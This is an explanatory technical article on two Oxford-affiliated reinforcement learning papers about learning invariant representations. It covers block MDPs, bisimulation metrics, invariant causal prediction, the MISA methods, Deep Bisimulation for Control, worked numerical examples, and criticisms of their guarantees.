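# Invariant representations in reinforcement learning: two papers co-authored by Oxford's OATML group

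## Irrelevant features in reinforcement learning and the ideas used against them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. When an agent learns from camera images, much of each image may be irrelevant to the task, and an agent that comes to rely on irrelevant details fails when they change. Two papers from Yarin Gal's group at Oxford, OATML (Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning), and its collaborators propose ways to train agents to ignore such details. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020), Zhang, Lyle and colleagues compare several training environments and keep what stays stable across them. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2021), Zhang, McAllister and colleagues train the agent's encoder, which turns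 each image into a short vector called its code, so that distances between codes match differences in future reward and behaviour.

Amy Zhang, of McGill University and Facebook AI Research, led both projects and shared first authorship with Clare Lyle of Oxford on the first paper and Rowan McAllister of Berkeley on the second. Four of the eight authors in 2020 were from Oxford, including Gal, who was the only Oxford author among the five in 2021. The second paper is therefore at least as much Berkeley and Facebook's work as Oxford's. Zhang and colleagues presented the first paper at a workshop on causal learning at ICLR 2020 and then at ICML, both leading machine learning conferences, and gave the second as a talk at ICLR 2021. The later paper cites the earlier one for one of its theorems, and the two share most of their concepts.

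### States, observations and the block MDP

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state.

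In practice, an agent rarely observes the state directly. Moving a robot's camera or changing the light in the room alters the images but not the physics. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen, where new wallpaper changes every image but doesn't affect the task. Their 2021 paper uses the example of driving, where clouds and roadside architecture fill much of the view, but decisions should depend on the direction of the road and the positions of other cars. They point out that popular simulated benchmarks don't show this difficulty, because almost everything that changes on screen matters to the task. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, still list redundant variables and nuisance information among the things that make reinforcement learning less effective.

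Wallpaper and clouds are distractors, which are parts of the observation with no effect on present or future reward. A distractor that varies at random wastes the agent's effort, but with enough experience the agent should learn to ignore it. Spurious features are more dangerous distractors because they happen to correlate with something relevant during training and stop doing so later. Suppose the dirty dishes are to the left of the sink in every training kitchen with green wallpaper. An agent can learn to go left when it sees green and collect full reward throughout training, and more practice in the same kitchens would only reinforce the habit. It would then go the wrong way in a new green kitchen where the dishes are on the right.

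Both papers use the block MDP, a model that separates the environment's underlying state from what the agent observes. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) named it in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. The model has a finite set of hidden states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent never sees the hidden state s, only an observation x drawn from a distribution q(x|s). The space of possible observations may be infinite, but the model assumes that each observation can come from only one hidden state. Observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one per state, and there is a function, called a perfect decoder, that maps each observation back to its state.

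The assumption rules out any observation that could come from two hidden states. A still photograph of a swinging pendulum violates it, since the same picture fits a pendulum moving left and one moving right. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues deal with this by stacking images into a single observation, which they treat as an approximation of the full state. Du and colleagues concede that the assumption looks severe, but defend it as necessary for efficient learning if the reward may depend on the hidden state in any way. The benefit is large because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an agent with a good decoder faces a problem with only a handful of states, however many images there are.

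In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues extend the model to a family of environments. The environments share the same hidden states, actions, dynamics and reward, but each produces observations in its own way. An image cannot represent different states in different environments. In the simplest version, the irrelevant part of the observation is fresh noise at every step. That does not describe clouds, which drift from one frame to the next, so Zhang and colleagues also allow distractors with their own dynamics. These dynamics may differ between environments as long as they do not affect the expected reward.

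### Treating states as the same: bisimulation

A perfect decoder is a state abstraction, a mapping that treats different observations as the same state for the purpose of acting. Walsh, Li and Littman note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that decision makers who group states in this way usually find solutions faster. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example of the redundancy that abstraction removes. An agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, and an exact copy of the grid is added so that every move lands the agent on either layer with equal chance. This doubles the number of states, but each cell and its copy are equivalent for planning.

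The bisimulation relation makes "the same place" precise. Computer scientists first used it to compare concurrent processes, and Givan, Dean and Greig carried it over to MDPs in 2003. A grouping of states is a bisimulation relation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

- they give the same reward, R(s,a) = R(t,a);
- they have the same chance of moving into each group G, P(G|s,a) = P(G|t,a).

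The second condition is defined in terms of the grouping itself because two kitchens with different wallpaper lead to different next images but to the same next group. Putting every state in its own group always meets the conditions, so the interesting grouping is the coarsest one. For a small MDP, a computer can find it by starting with all states in one group and splitting groups wherever rewards or transition probabilities differ. States in the same final group have the same optimal value. Another name for this kind of grouping is a model-irrelevance abstraction, and the 2020 paper's methods, MISA, are named after it.

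Exact equality is a fragile requirement. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from a 2004 conference, describe a small MDP in which only one state, v, pays any reward. Two other states count as bisimilar only if they lead to v with exactly the same probability. Any difference separates them completely, even if v pays next to nothing, and probabilities estimated from data will practically never agree exactly. Their remedy was to replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance. (Doina Precup went on to co-author the 2020 paper.) The 2021 paper writes this bisimulation metric as

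d(s,t) = max over actions a of [ (1 − c) · |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + c · W1(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a); d) ]

where c, at least 0 and below 1, sets the weight of the future against the present. Ferns and colleagues call the discount factor γ a natural choice for it.

W1 is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. Ferns and colleagues explain it through supply and demand. One copy of the states holds goods in proportion to the first distribution, a second copy orders goods in proportion to the second, and shipping one unit from state s to state t costs d(s,t). The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest shipping plan. Moving probability between states that behave alike adds almost nothing to this distance, so the metric can stay small even when the pixels change greatly.

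The formula defines the distance d in terms of itself. Ferns and colleagues proved that starting with all distances at zero and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to a distance that satisfies the formula and is zero exactly for bisimilar states.

In a simple example, state A always returns to itself with a reward of 1 per step, and state B always returns to itself with a reward of 0.5. Castro shows that when transitions are deterministic, the Wasserstein term is just the distance between the two next states, which here are A and B again. With c = 0.9, the distance between A and B therefore satisfies d = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9d, which gives d = 0.5. Repeated application starting from 0 gives 0.05, 0.095, 0.1355 and so on, approaching 0.5. If γ is also 0.9, the two states have values of 10 and 5, and the gap of 5 equals d/(1 − c). In general, the gap in optimal value between two states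 is at most d/(1 − c), provided c is at least γ.

Two more states have equal rewards and a single action. The first moves to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4; the second moves to each with probability 0.5. The optimal transport plan moves 0.1 of probability over a distance of 0.5, so W1 is 0.05 and the two states lie 0.045 apart. Under the exact relation, they would simply count as different. Two states that differ only in wallpaper have equal rewards now and at every later step, so their distance is zero.

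The formula resembles a contest because it takes a maximum over actions and a minimum over shipping plans, and Zurek and colleagues turn it into a formal game. One player picks the action most likely to expose a difference between the two states, and the other matches up the next states to hide it. Zurek and colleagues study problems without discounting, where such distances can become infinite. In the example of A and B, removing discounting turns the equation into d = 0.5 + d, which no finite number satisfies.

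The exact metric is infeasible to compute for an agent that learns from images, because it requires going through every pair of states. It is also pessimistic, because it counts differences under actions that no sensible agent would take. In Castro's example, two states have the same optimal value, but the best action is a in one and b in the other. Because the metric compares a with a and b with b, the distance it assigns between the two states equals their optimal value. Castro proposed an on-policy version that compares states only under the actions the current policy takes, and the 2021 paper bases its training loss on that version.

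### Stability across environments as a sign of causation

Computing the metric requires knowing or estimating the rewards and transition probabilities. Statisticians approached irrelevant variables differently, by asking which relationships hold when circumstances change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that a model predicting a target Y from all its direct causes keeps working when someone intervenes on any variable in the system other than Y. A prediction from variables that are only correlated with Y, such as its consequences, can go badly wrong under such interventions.

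Invariant causal prediction (ICP) uses this property to search for the causes of Y. The statistician collects data from several environments without needing to know what changed between them. For each subset of the variables, ICP tests whether the subset's relationship with Y is the same in every environment. It then reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. This rule is cautious. If the environments are all alike, too many subsets pass and ICP reports no causes, which is better than reporting false ones.

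ICP needs a list of meaningful variables, but an image consists only of pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) aims to adapt the same idea for neural networks. Its example is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most of the cows in its training photographs stood in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The classifier then fails on a cow at the beach. If the photographs come from two countries, with 80 per cent of the cows on grass in one and 90 per cent in the other, the link between cows and grass is strong in both but varies, while the shape of a cow stays the same. That variation is a clue that the background is unreliable, but the usual practice of shuffling the two sets together discards it.

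Invariant risk minimization (IRM) seeks features for which the same predictor is the best possible in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. The noise in X1 and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from X1 alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. The best prediction from X1 and X2 together gives them weights of about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. This second predictor is more accurate in training but fails once something else starts to drive X2. The problem shows up in training only as a difference in weights between environments, and that difference depends on which environments are chosen. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that IRM's success rests on the assumption that spurious correlations vary across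 the training environments while the relevant relationships stay the same.

### Why the reward alone is too narrow a target

In reinforcement learning, the reward alone is not enough as the target Y, though it is the obvious candidate. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright on top of it. The current reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. A motionless upright pole earns the same reward as one swinging quickly through upright, but the second is about to fall. Zhang and colleagues note that the agent also needs the velocities of the cart and the pole to predict the return.

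Zhang and colleagues therefore aim to keep the causal ancestors of the reward, which are the variables that affect it now or at any later step. If x1 influences the next value of x2, and x2 alone sets the reward, the agent must keep both. ICP finds only direct causes, so the 2020 method applies it repeatedly, working backwards from the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under the paper's assumptions, keeping only the ancestors yields a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment of the family, including those the agent has never seen.

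This theorem connects the causal ideas to bisimulation, and the second paper borrows it. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues restated it in the other direction, saying that grouping observations by the bisimulation metric produces groups that correspond to the causal ancestors of the reward. This claim is stronger than the original result, which shows that keeping the ancestors is enough, but not that every bisimulation grouping must retain all of them.

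## Invariant causal prediction for block MDPs (2020): learning from several environments

The causal ancestors of the reward are enough, but an agent still has to work out which variables they are. Zhang and colleagues propose to find them by comparing a few informative training environments. Earlier studies had found that agents given standard training needed many thousands of environments before they could cope with new ones, which is far too many for a real robot. In the dishwashing example, the agent would practise in two or three kitchens and then have to work in any other kitchen without further training.

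### What may differ between environments

The theory treats each observation as a list of variables that the agent can read directly. Some of them make up the hidden state and the rest are distractors. Besides the block assumption, Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions about causes:

- Variables at one step influence only the current reward and the variables at the next step. Given the current observation, the next values of any two variables are independent.
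- Each environment results from an intervention on a single variable. A hard intervention sets the variable's value outright, and a soft one changes its distribution, for example by adding noise.

The appendix adds the important condition that interventions may affect only variables that are not causal ancestors of the reward. The theory therefore covers changes in appearance, such as different wallpaper in each kitchen, but not changes in physics, such as heavier plates. If an intervention changed an ancestor, the hidden state would evolve differently in different environments, and one abstraction could no longer be valid for all of them.

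Theorem 1, the result that keeping only the ancestors is enough, depends on these assumptions. Its proof shows that two observations with the same ancestor values meet both conditions for bisimulation. Their expected rewards are equal because the reward depends on nothing else. The next values of their ancestors also have the same probability distribution, because anything that influences an ancestor is itself an ancestor and no environment interferes with these variables. The distractors may behave differently, but their probabilities sum to 1 and drop out of the calculation.

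A second result is that the agent can identify the ancestors from data if the reward and the dynamics are linear and the training environments meet, for each ancestor, the conditions that Peters and colleagues set for ICP. Without enough interventions, the data may not determine the set of ancestors. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a variable that is constant throughout training. Suppose every training kitchen has green wallpaper. The ancestors alone form a valid abstraction of the training environments, but so do the ancestors plus the wallpaper colour. The larger set fails if the colour varies in a test kitchen, because states that always led to green now lead to other colours.

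The conditions for the two results are hard to satisfy together. ICP can confirm a cause only if leaving it out makes the prediction unstable across environments. Suppose the environments differ only in their distractors, as the appendix requires, and the agent behaves the same way in all of them. The reward then has the same distribution everywhere, so a prediction that uses no variables passes ICP's test, and ICP reports no causes. Differences in the agent's behaviour could make the reward distribution vary, but success would then depend on how the agent collects its data.

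### Linear MISA

The first of the paper's two methods, linear MISA, needs a store of past experience in which each step carries a label for its environment. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of kept variables and a list of targets that contains only the reward.
2. Take a target from the list and use ICP to find its direct causes at the previous step (or at the same step, for the reward).
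3. Add these causes to the kept set, and put any new ones on the list of targets.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

In the earlier example, x1 influences x2, and x2 alone sets the reward. The first run of ICP targets the reward and returns x2. The second targets x2 and returns x1. The third targets x1 and finds nothing new, so the method keeps x1 and x2. A distractor x3 that influences neither x1 nor x2 never enters the set. The printed pseudocode mistakenly adds x2 to the kept set before checking whether x2 is already there, so a literal implementation would skip the run on x2 and never find x1.

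Each run of ICP has some chance of a false result, and these chances add up. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error rate α by the number of variables. With α = 0.05 and three variables, each run is allowed an error rate of about 0.017. ICP can also find too few variables. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that even with unlimited data, ICP easily returns an empty set when there are too few interventions. If this happened for the reward in linear MISA, the search would end immediately.

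Computing time is another limit, because ICP tests subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and a small image has thousands of pixels. Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any useful invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relationships. No algorithm, ICP or otherwise, can therefore solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem stays hard even when the data determine the right answer. Gu and colleagues offer a faster method, but it needs extra assumptions about how the variables are related.

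### Neural MISA

For images, Zhang and colleagues replace the search over subsets with neural networks. An encoder shared by all environments maps each observation to a code z, which should contain what matters for the reward. A second encoder, specific to each environment, maps the same observation to a code η, which should contain everything else. A shared dynamics model predicts the next z from the current z and the action, and an environment-specific model does the same for η. A decoder then predicts the next observation from the two predicted codes.

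Three terms make up the training loss:

J_ALL = J_D + α_R · J_R − α_C · H

J_D is the squared error of the predicted next observation, and J_R is the squared error of a reward prediction based on z. H is the uncertainty in the output of a classifier that predicts from z which environment an observation belongs to. The classifier is trained to be accurate, while the shared encoder is trained to make the classifier's output as uncertain as possible, which with two environments means a 50–50 guess. The weights α_R and α_C set the importance of the last two terms.

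The classifier term in the loss penalises encoding the background colour in z if the colour reveals the environment. It does not penalise encoding a distractor that looks the same in every training environment, such as drifting clouds. One of the two codes must carry the clouds so that the decoder can rebuild the image, but the loss does not determine which. The classifier term may also remove relevant variables from z, because these also reveal the environment if the agent visits different parts of the task in different environments.

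The guarantee that the data determine the right variables covers only linear relationships between known variables. It does not apply to neural MISA.

### Error bounds

Zhang and colleagues instead bound the damage that an imperfect learned model can do. For any fixed policy, the value of an action in the true environment and its value in the learned model differ by at most

(J_R + γ · L · J_D) / (1 − γ)

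In this formula, J_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for any observation and action. J_D is the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next code. L limits how much the value can change per unit of distance between codes. The proof adds up the errors over time. Each step contributes at most J_R + γLJ_D, and the error carried over from later steps is multiplied by γ.

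If both errors are 0.01, L is 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is (0.01 + 0.0099)/0.01 = 1.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, so the bound is about 2 per cent of the range. The bound depends heavily on L. With L = 50, the same errors give a bound of 50.5, about half the range.

The bound uses the largest error on any observation, including observations from environments the agent has never seen. Zhang and colleagues argue that the errors should shrink with the total number of samples from all environments, and that the number of environments matters less. This is plausible for average errors on familiar images, but more samples from two kitchens do not limit the largest error in a third.

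Another theorem deals with new environments more directly, and the workshop version by Zhang and colleagues explains its proof best. Suppose the abstraction is valid in two environments, and a learned dynamics model has an average error of δ in the first. Its error in the second is then at most δ + 2L·W1, where W1 is the Wasserstein distance between the codes the agent encounters in each environment, and L here limits how quickly the true and learned dynamics change with the code. The proof matches each code in the new environment with one in the old. The model's error at the new code is at most its error at the old code plus the changes in the true and predicted next codes between the two. If the encoder ignores distractors completely and the agent behaves identically in both environments, W1 is zero and the model is as accurate in the new environment as in the old. Zhang and colleagues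 acknowledge that the theorem's requirements are hard to guarantee in practice.

### Experiments

The test of linear MISA uses three variables. At each step, x1 is its own previous value plus noise, x2 is the previous value of x1 plus noise, and x3 is the previous value of x2 plus noise. (Earlier versions of the paper give different equations.) Zhang and colleagues created three training environments by changing the noise of each variable. Linear MISA kept x1 and x2 and discarded x3. The researchers then trained one linear predictor on x1 and x2 and another on all three variables, and tested both in environments where x3 was set to new values. The first predictor had no generalization error, but the second had put some weight on x3, so its error could grow without limit.

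This outcome follows almost automatically once ICP has discarded x3. The more important result is that ICP found the right variables, but it used interventions on x1 and x2 to do so. The appendix rules out such interventions because both variables are ancestors of the reward. ICP can still work in that case, but Theorem 1 no longer applies.

The next test used images from Cheetah Run, a task in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, in which a simulated animal learns to run. The two training environments had different random background colours, and the test environments had two other colours. The networks had to predict what would happen next. Zhang and colleagues compared neural MISA with MISA trained on one environment, a single model trained on the pooled data from both, and IRM. They ran each method 10 times with different random seeds. MISA with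 two environments predicted best on the new colours. IRM's error started much higher and fell very slowly. Changing the colour of a plain background is a very mild change compared with adding moving clouds or traffic.

The third test concerned imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. Zhang and colleagues trained an expert on the cheetah's joint positions and similar measurements, recorded its behaviour from two camera angles, and tested how well the learners predicted its actions from a third angle, again with 10 seeds. The error on the new angle rose during training for MISA, but much more slowly than for the single-environment and pooled baselines. IRM beat MISA after considerable tuning, a result that appears in the ICML version but not in the version of June 2020. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IRM may have benefited from the fixed set of recordings,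 since in other tests the data change as the agent learns.

Only the fourth test involved an agent learning from reward. In cartpole swing-up, the agent must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The agent received measurements instead of images, plus a label for the environment and a spurious copy of one measurement. The copy was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. Zhang and colleagues also added a little noise to the true measurement but not to the copy, which made agents more likely to rely on the copy. All agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their returns. Over 10 seeds, MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than plain SAC on the pooled data or SAC with an IRM penalty. Plain SAC failed in the test environment even without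 the added noise.

IRM was a weak baseline in this test. Zhang and colleagues tried penalty weights from 100 down to 0.01, and the agent learned nothing, even in the training environments, until the weight reached 0.01. The original IRM paper used a weight of 1,000 in its test on coloured digits. MISA's advantage over IRM may therefore be due in large part to IRM's difficulty with reinforcement learning. The comparison with pooled training is more informative, though it involves only one spurious number and one new multiplier.

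### Criticism of IRM and later work on invariance

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), the main published criticism of IRM, appeared a few months after the ICML paper. It studies a classification problem with two kinds of hidden features. Invariant features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while environmental features have one that varies. When the observations are a linear function of these features, IRM's best solution ignores the environmental features only if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, a combination of environmental features can appear invariant across the training environments, and using it lowers the training error.

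For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and two environmental features average 3 and 1 times the label in one environment and 1 and 3 times the label in a second. Their sum averages 4 times the label in both, so if the noise is also the same, the sum meets IRM's test for invariance. In a third environment where both features average −2 times the label, the sum averages −4 times the label and so tends to predict the wrong label.

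Neural MISA requires that the code not reveal the environment, whereas IRM requires a single best predictor. This difference doesn't help in this example if both labels are equally common, because the sum then has the same distribution in both training environments and MISA's classifier could not use it to distinguish them. The cartpole test avoided the problem because it had two training environments and only one spurious copy.

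The result for nonlinear observations is more damaging. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's criterion and agrees with the ideal one on nearly all the training data. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and if the correlations reverse, it can be wrong almost every time. They conclude that IRM works in such cases only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ordinary training would do about as well. Their theorem does not cover MISA's loss, but MISA's classifier is also applied only to training images, so it gives no assurance about very different ones.

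Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that even in very simple cases, the practical version of IRM can miss the intended invariance and generalize worse than ordinary training. They also found that it is extremely sensitive to which samples it receives. This fits the trouble Zhang and colleagues had tuning it.

These criticisms don't affect linear MISA's guarantee, because ICP tests known variables, but they weaken the broader suggestion that a similar method can learn invariant features from images of a few environments. Gu and colleagues also point out that invariance discards useful information even when it works. If 95 per cent of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70 per cent in another, an invariant classifier ignores the grass, although grass would still be a useful clue in any new environment where most cows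 stand on it. The cartpole agent likewise ignores a noise-free copy of a measurement, which protects it against a changed multiplier.

Researchers have continued to develop the approach. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a 2021 method that applies a similar idea to imitation learning, and a 2023 method that repeatedly tests subsets of variables for invariance. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines an abstraction's error relative to a stated set of interventions and environments, and aims for robustness when that set is somewhat wrong. This is relevant to Theorem 1, because its guarantee is exact but applies only to a family of environments that meets every assumption.

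### Causal confusion and exploration

Clare Lyle, Amy Zhang and Yarin Gal returned to spurious features in a 2021 workshop paper, *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*. Causal confusion is the mistake of relying on a correlate of the right action instead of its cause. Researchers already knew of it from imitation learning, where *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* showed that giving a learner more information can make it perform worse. The 2021 paper found that it also affects agents that gather their own experience. If the agent explores too little, even algorithms with formal guarantees of efficient learning can rely on spurious correlations. The paper proposes an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses through the agent's own actions, which avoided causal confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks. The agent has to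 create the informative differences that the experimenter supplied in the 2020 paper by choosing the environments. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023), which Gal also co-authored, studied agents that must learn from existing data.

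## Deep Bisimulation for Control (2021): learning from reward without reconstructing images

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the 2021 method, uses the reward to determine which parts of an image matter. Unlike Neural MISA, it can learn in a single environment, without relying on differences between labelled training environments, and it does not train a decoder to rebuild images.

### Why reconstruction keeps the clouds

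An agent that has received little reward has little to learn from, so researchers often also train its encoder to keep enough information for a decoder to rebuild the image. The loss typically adds up errors over all pixels. A cloud may fill a third of the view from a car, while the brake lights of the car ahead fill a few pixels, so an encoder with limited capacity lowers its loss more by storing the cloud. Predicting the next image has the same problem, because the cloud will appear there too. Zhang and colleagues argue that no method based on reconstruction can discard such details, since the decoder needs them to rebuild the image.

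Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) argue for modelling images in *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (SLAC). SLAC trains a model of how hidden codes change over time and produce images, by making the observed images as likely as possible under that model. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to act from the codes. Images supply a rich training signal before the agent has made any progress on the task, whereas an agent that learns from reward alone must work out what to look at and how to act at the same time. The image signal is an advantage when almost everything on screen matters to the task.

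Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, had already tried to learn without reconstructing images. Their encoder learns by predicting the reward and the next code. When they added different prediction tasks to a standard agent on Atari games, predicting the next code worked better than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next one. They concluded that modelling the frames forces irrelevant information into the code. But when they trained the encoder on the DeepMDP losses alone, the codes shrank to zero, because a code that never changes is perfectly predictable. The agent matched the performance of one with a random, untrained encoder only after they added a reconstruction loss.

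DeepMDP also has a theorem showing that if its losses are small, two states with similar codes must be close in the bisimulation metric. This keeps the encoder from merging states that differ but does not require it to merge equivalent ones, so two images of the same road under different skies may still have very different codes. DBC aims to make the distance between two codes equal to the bisimulation distance between their states.

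Contrastive methods are another alternative to reconstruction. One common version trains the encoder to recognise which future observation follows the current one. Zhang and colleagues object that such an encoder tends to retain all predictable information, including details irrelevant to the task, such as a drifting cloud.

### One training step

DBC adds its own losses to SAC. At each step:

1. The encoder turns the current stack of images into a code of 50 numbers, and the policy chooses an action from the code.
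2. The agent takes the action and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation in a memory that holds up to a million steps.
3. The program draws 128 stored steps at random and shuffles a copy of them, which gives each step a random partner.
4. SAC updates the policy and the value estimates. The error in the value estimates also adjusts the encoder.
5. The encoder loss moves the distance between the two codes in each pair towards a target.
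6. A dynamics model learns to predict the next code from the current code and action. This update adjusts the encoder as well.

Zhang and colleagues keep the last three updates separate because a single combined loss was less stable. The update of the dynamics model is a self-prediction loss, which DBC shares with DeepMDP. It doesn't remove distractors by itself, since an encoder could store the drifting cloud and still predict the next code well. The encoder loss has to do that work. For a pair of stored steps i and j, it is

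J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W2(P̂(·|z_i,a_i), P̂(·|z_j,a_j)) )²

Here z is a code, r is a reward and a is an action. The L1 distance ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the entries of the two codes. P̂ is the dynamics model's prediction of the next code, and W2 is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that averages the squared distances over which probability is moved, then takes the square root. The last two terms form the target, which is the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted distance between the predictions of the next code.

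Suppose the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, W2 is 0.2, and γ is 0.99, as in the paper. The target distance is 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.498. If the codes are currently 1.0 apart, the loss is (1.0 − 0.498)², or about 0.252, and the update moves them closer together. If they were 0.2 apart, the update would move them further apart.

When the same robot pose and action appear against two backgrounds, the rewards are equal, and the target is 0 once the predicted next codes agree. Early in training these codes differ because the encoder still reacts to the background, so the first targets are above zero and repeated updates have to shrink them.

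To keep this process stable, DBC stops the gradient through the codes inside W2, treating them as constants. The update then moves the current codes towards the target without moving the target. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, describe this as an approximation of applying the metric's formula repeatedly.

W2 is cheap to compute because the dynamics model predicts a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. For two Gaussians,

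W2² = ‖μ_i − μ_j‖₂² + ‖Σ_i^(1/2) − Σ_j^(1/2)‖_F²

The first term is the squared straight-line (L2) distance between the means. The second sums the squared differences between the entries of the two matrix square roots, which are the standard deviations when the variables are independent. If the means are 0.12 apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.16, W2 is √(0.0144 + 0.0256) = 0.2, as in the example.

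### What the loss changes in the metric

The loss departs from the exact bisimulation metric in several ways:

- It compares states under the actions taken, not under every possible action.
- It uses W2 instead of W1.
- It measures the distance between codes with L1, but the distance inside W2 with L2.
- It relies on learned dynamics instead of the true transition probabilities.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that the last three changes break the conditions under which a unique metric is proven to exist. Mixing L1 and L2 can change the distances greatly. Take states A and B again, which return to themselves forever with rewards of 1 and 0.5. With γ = 0.99, their values are 100 and 50, and the on-policy metric, in the scaling that the loss uses, puts them 50 apart. Suppose the dynamics model predicts their next codes exactly and without uncertainty. If the two codes differ equally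 in all 50 entries, the loss is already zero at an L1 distance of about 0.58. If they differ equally in only two entries, it is zero at about 1.67. The codes for A and B still differ, but the distance between them is no longer an upper bound on the difference in value, and the theory needs that bound.

Comparing states only under the current policy can also fail to distinguish states that need different actions. A car with an obstacle ahead on the left and a car with one ahead on the right can expect the same rewards if each steers around its obstacle. The on-policy distance between these situations is then zero, even though they require opposite actions. If the encoder gave both the same code, the policy would act the same way in each and hit one of the obstacles. The exact metric separates them because steering left has different consequences in each. In DBC, the value estimates depend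 on the action, so training them should help to separate the codes, but the encoder loss alone does not ensure this.

The comparison is also only roughly on-policy. The stored actions come from earlier policies, and the loss compares single recorded rewards, whereas the metric compares average rewards. If the policy earns 0 or 1 with equal chance in two identical states, the metric gives them a distance of zero, but their recorded rewards differ half the time. A workshop version from July 2020 describes a loss that avoids some of these problems by using a learned reward model and the policy's mean action. Both versions of the paper give the same main result for driving, so it is unclear which form of the loss produced it.

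### The theorems

The first theorem concerns a policy that keeps improving while the metric changes with it. Proofs for the exact metric start with all distances at zero and rely on them never shrinking as the formula is applied repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues note that this fails when the policy changes, since a better policy may bring two states closer together. They argue instead that the policy converges to the optimal one and that each fixed policy has its own metric, so the metric converges to that of the optimal policy.

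This argument assumes that every policy update is a true improvement. In DBC the policy sees only the codes, so a poor encoder can prevent the improvement on which the encoder's own convergence depends. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) allows for errors and bounds how far the policy's value eventually remains from the optimum by

(δ_GI + 2γ · δ_PE) / (1 − γ)²

where δ_GI is the error in improving the policy and δ_PE the error in evaluating it. With γ = 0.99, the denominator is 0.0001, so even errors of 0.001 in each give a bound of about 30.

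DBC's own value bound has a similar weakness. It supposes that someone groups states within a distance ε of each other and solves the smaller problem that results. The optimal value of a state in the original problem and the value of its group then differ by at most

2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

where c is the metric's weight on the future. As ε goes to zero, so does the difference. At γ = c = 0.99, however, ε = 0.001 gives a bound of 20, and ε = 0.01 gives 200. With rewards between 0 and 1, values cannot exceed 100, so the second bound says nothing. An ε of 0.01 is not a crude grouping either, because the largest possible distance in this metric is 1. A smaller c would not help, since the underlying result requires c to be at least γ. Errors in the encoder enter the formula in the same way as ε, and the relevant error is the largest over all pairs of states. The theorem shows that the goal is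 sound, but it cannot vouch for a trained network.

The remaining theorems connect DBC to the causal ancestors of the reward. Zhang and colleagues claim that a code whose distances match the metric contains information about all these ancestors and therefore suits any new reward that depends on a subset of them. A code learned for walking should work for running, because both depend on forward velocity and whatever contributes to it. It should not work for picking up objects, because the walking reward does not train the encoder to represent them.

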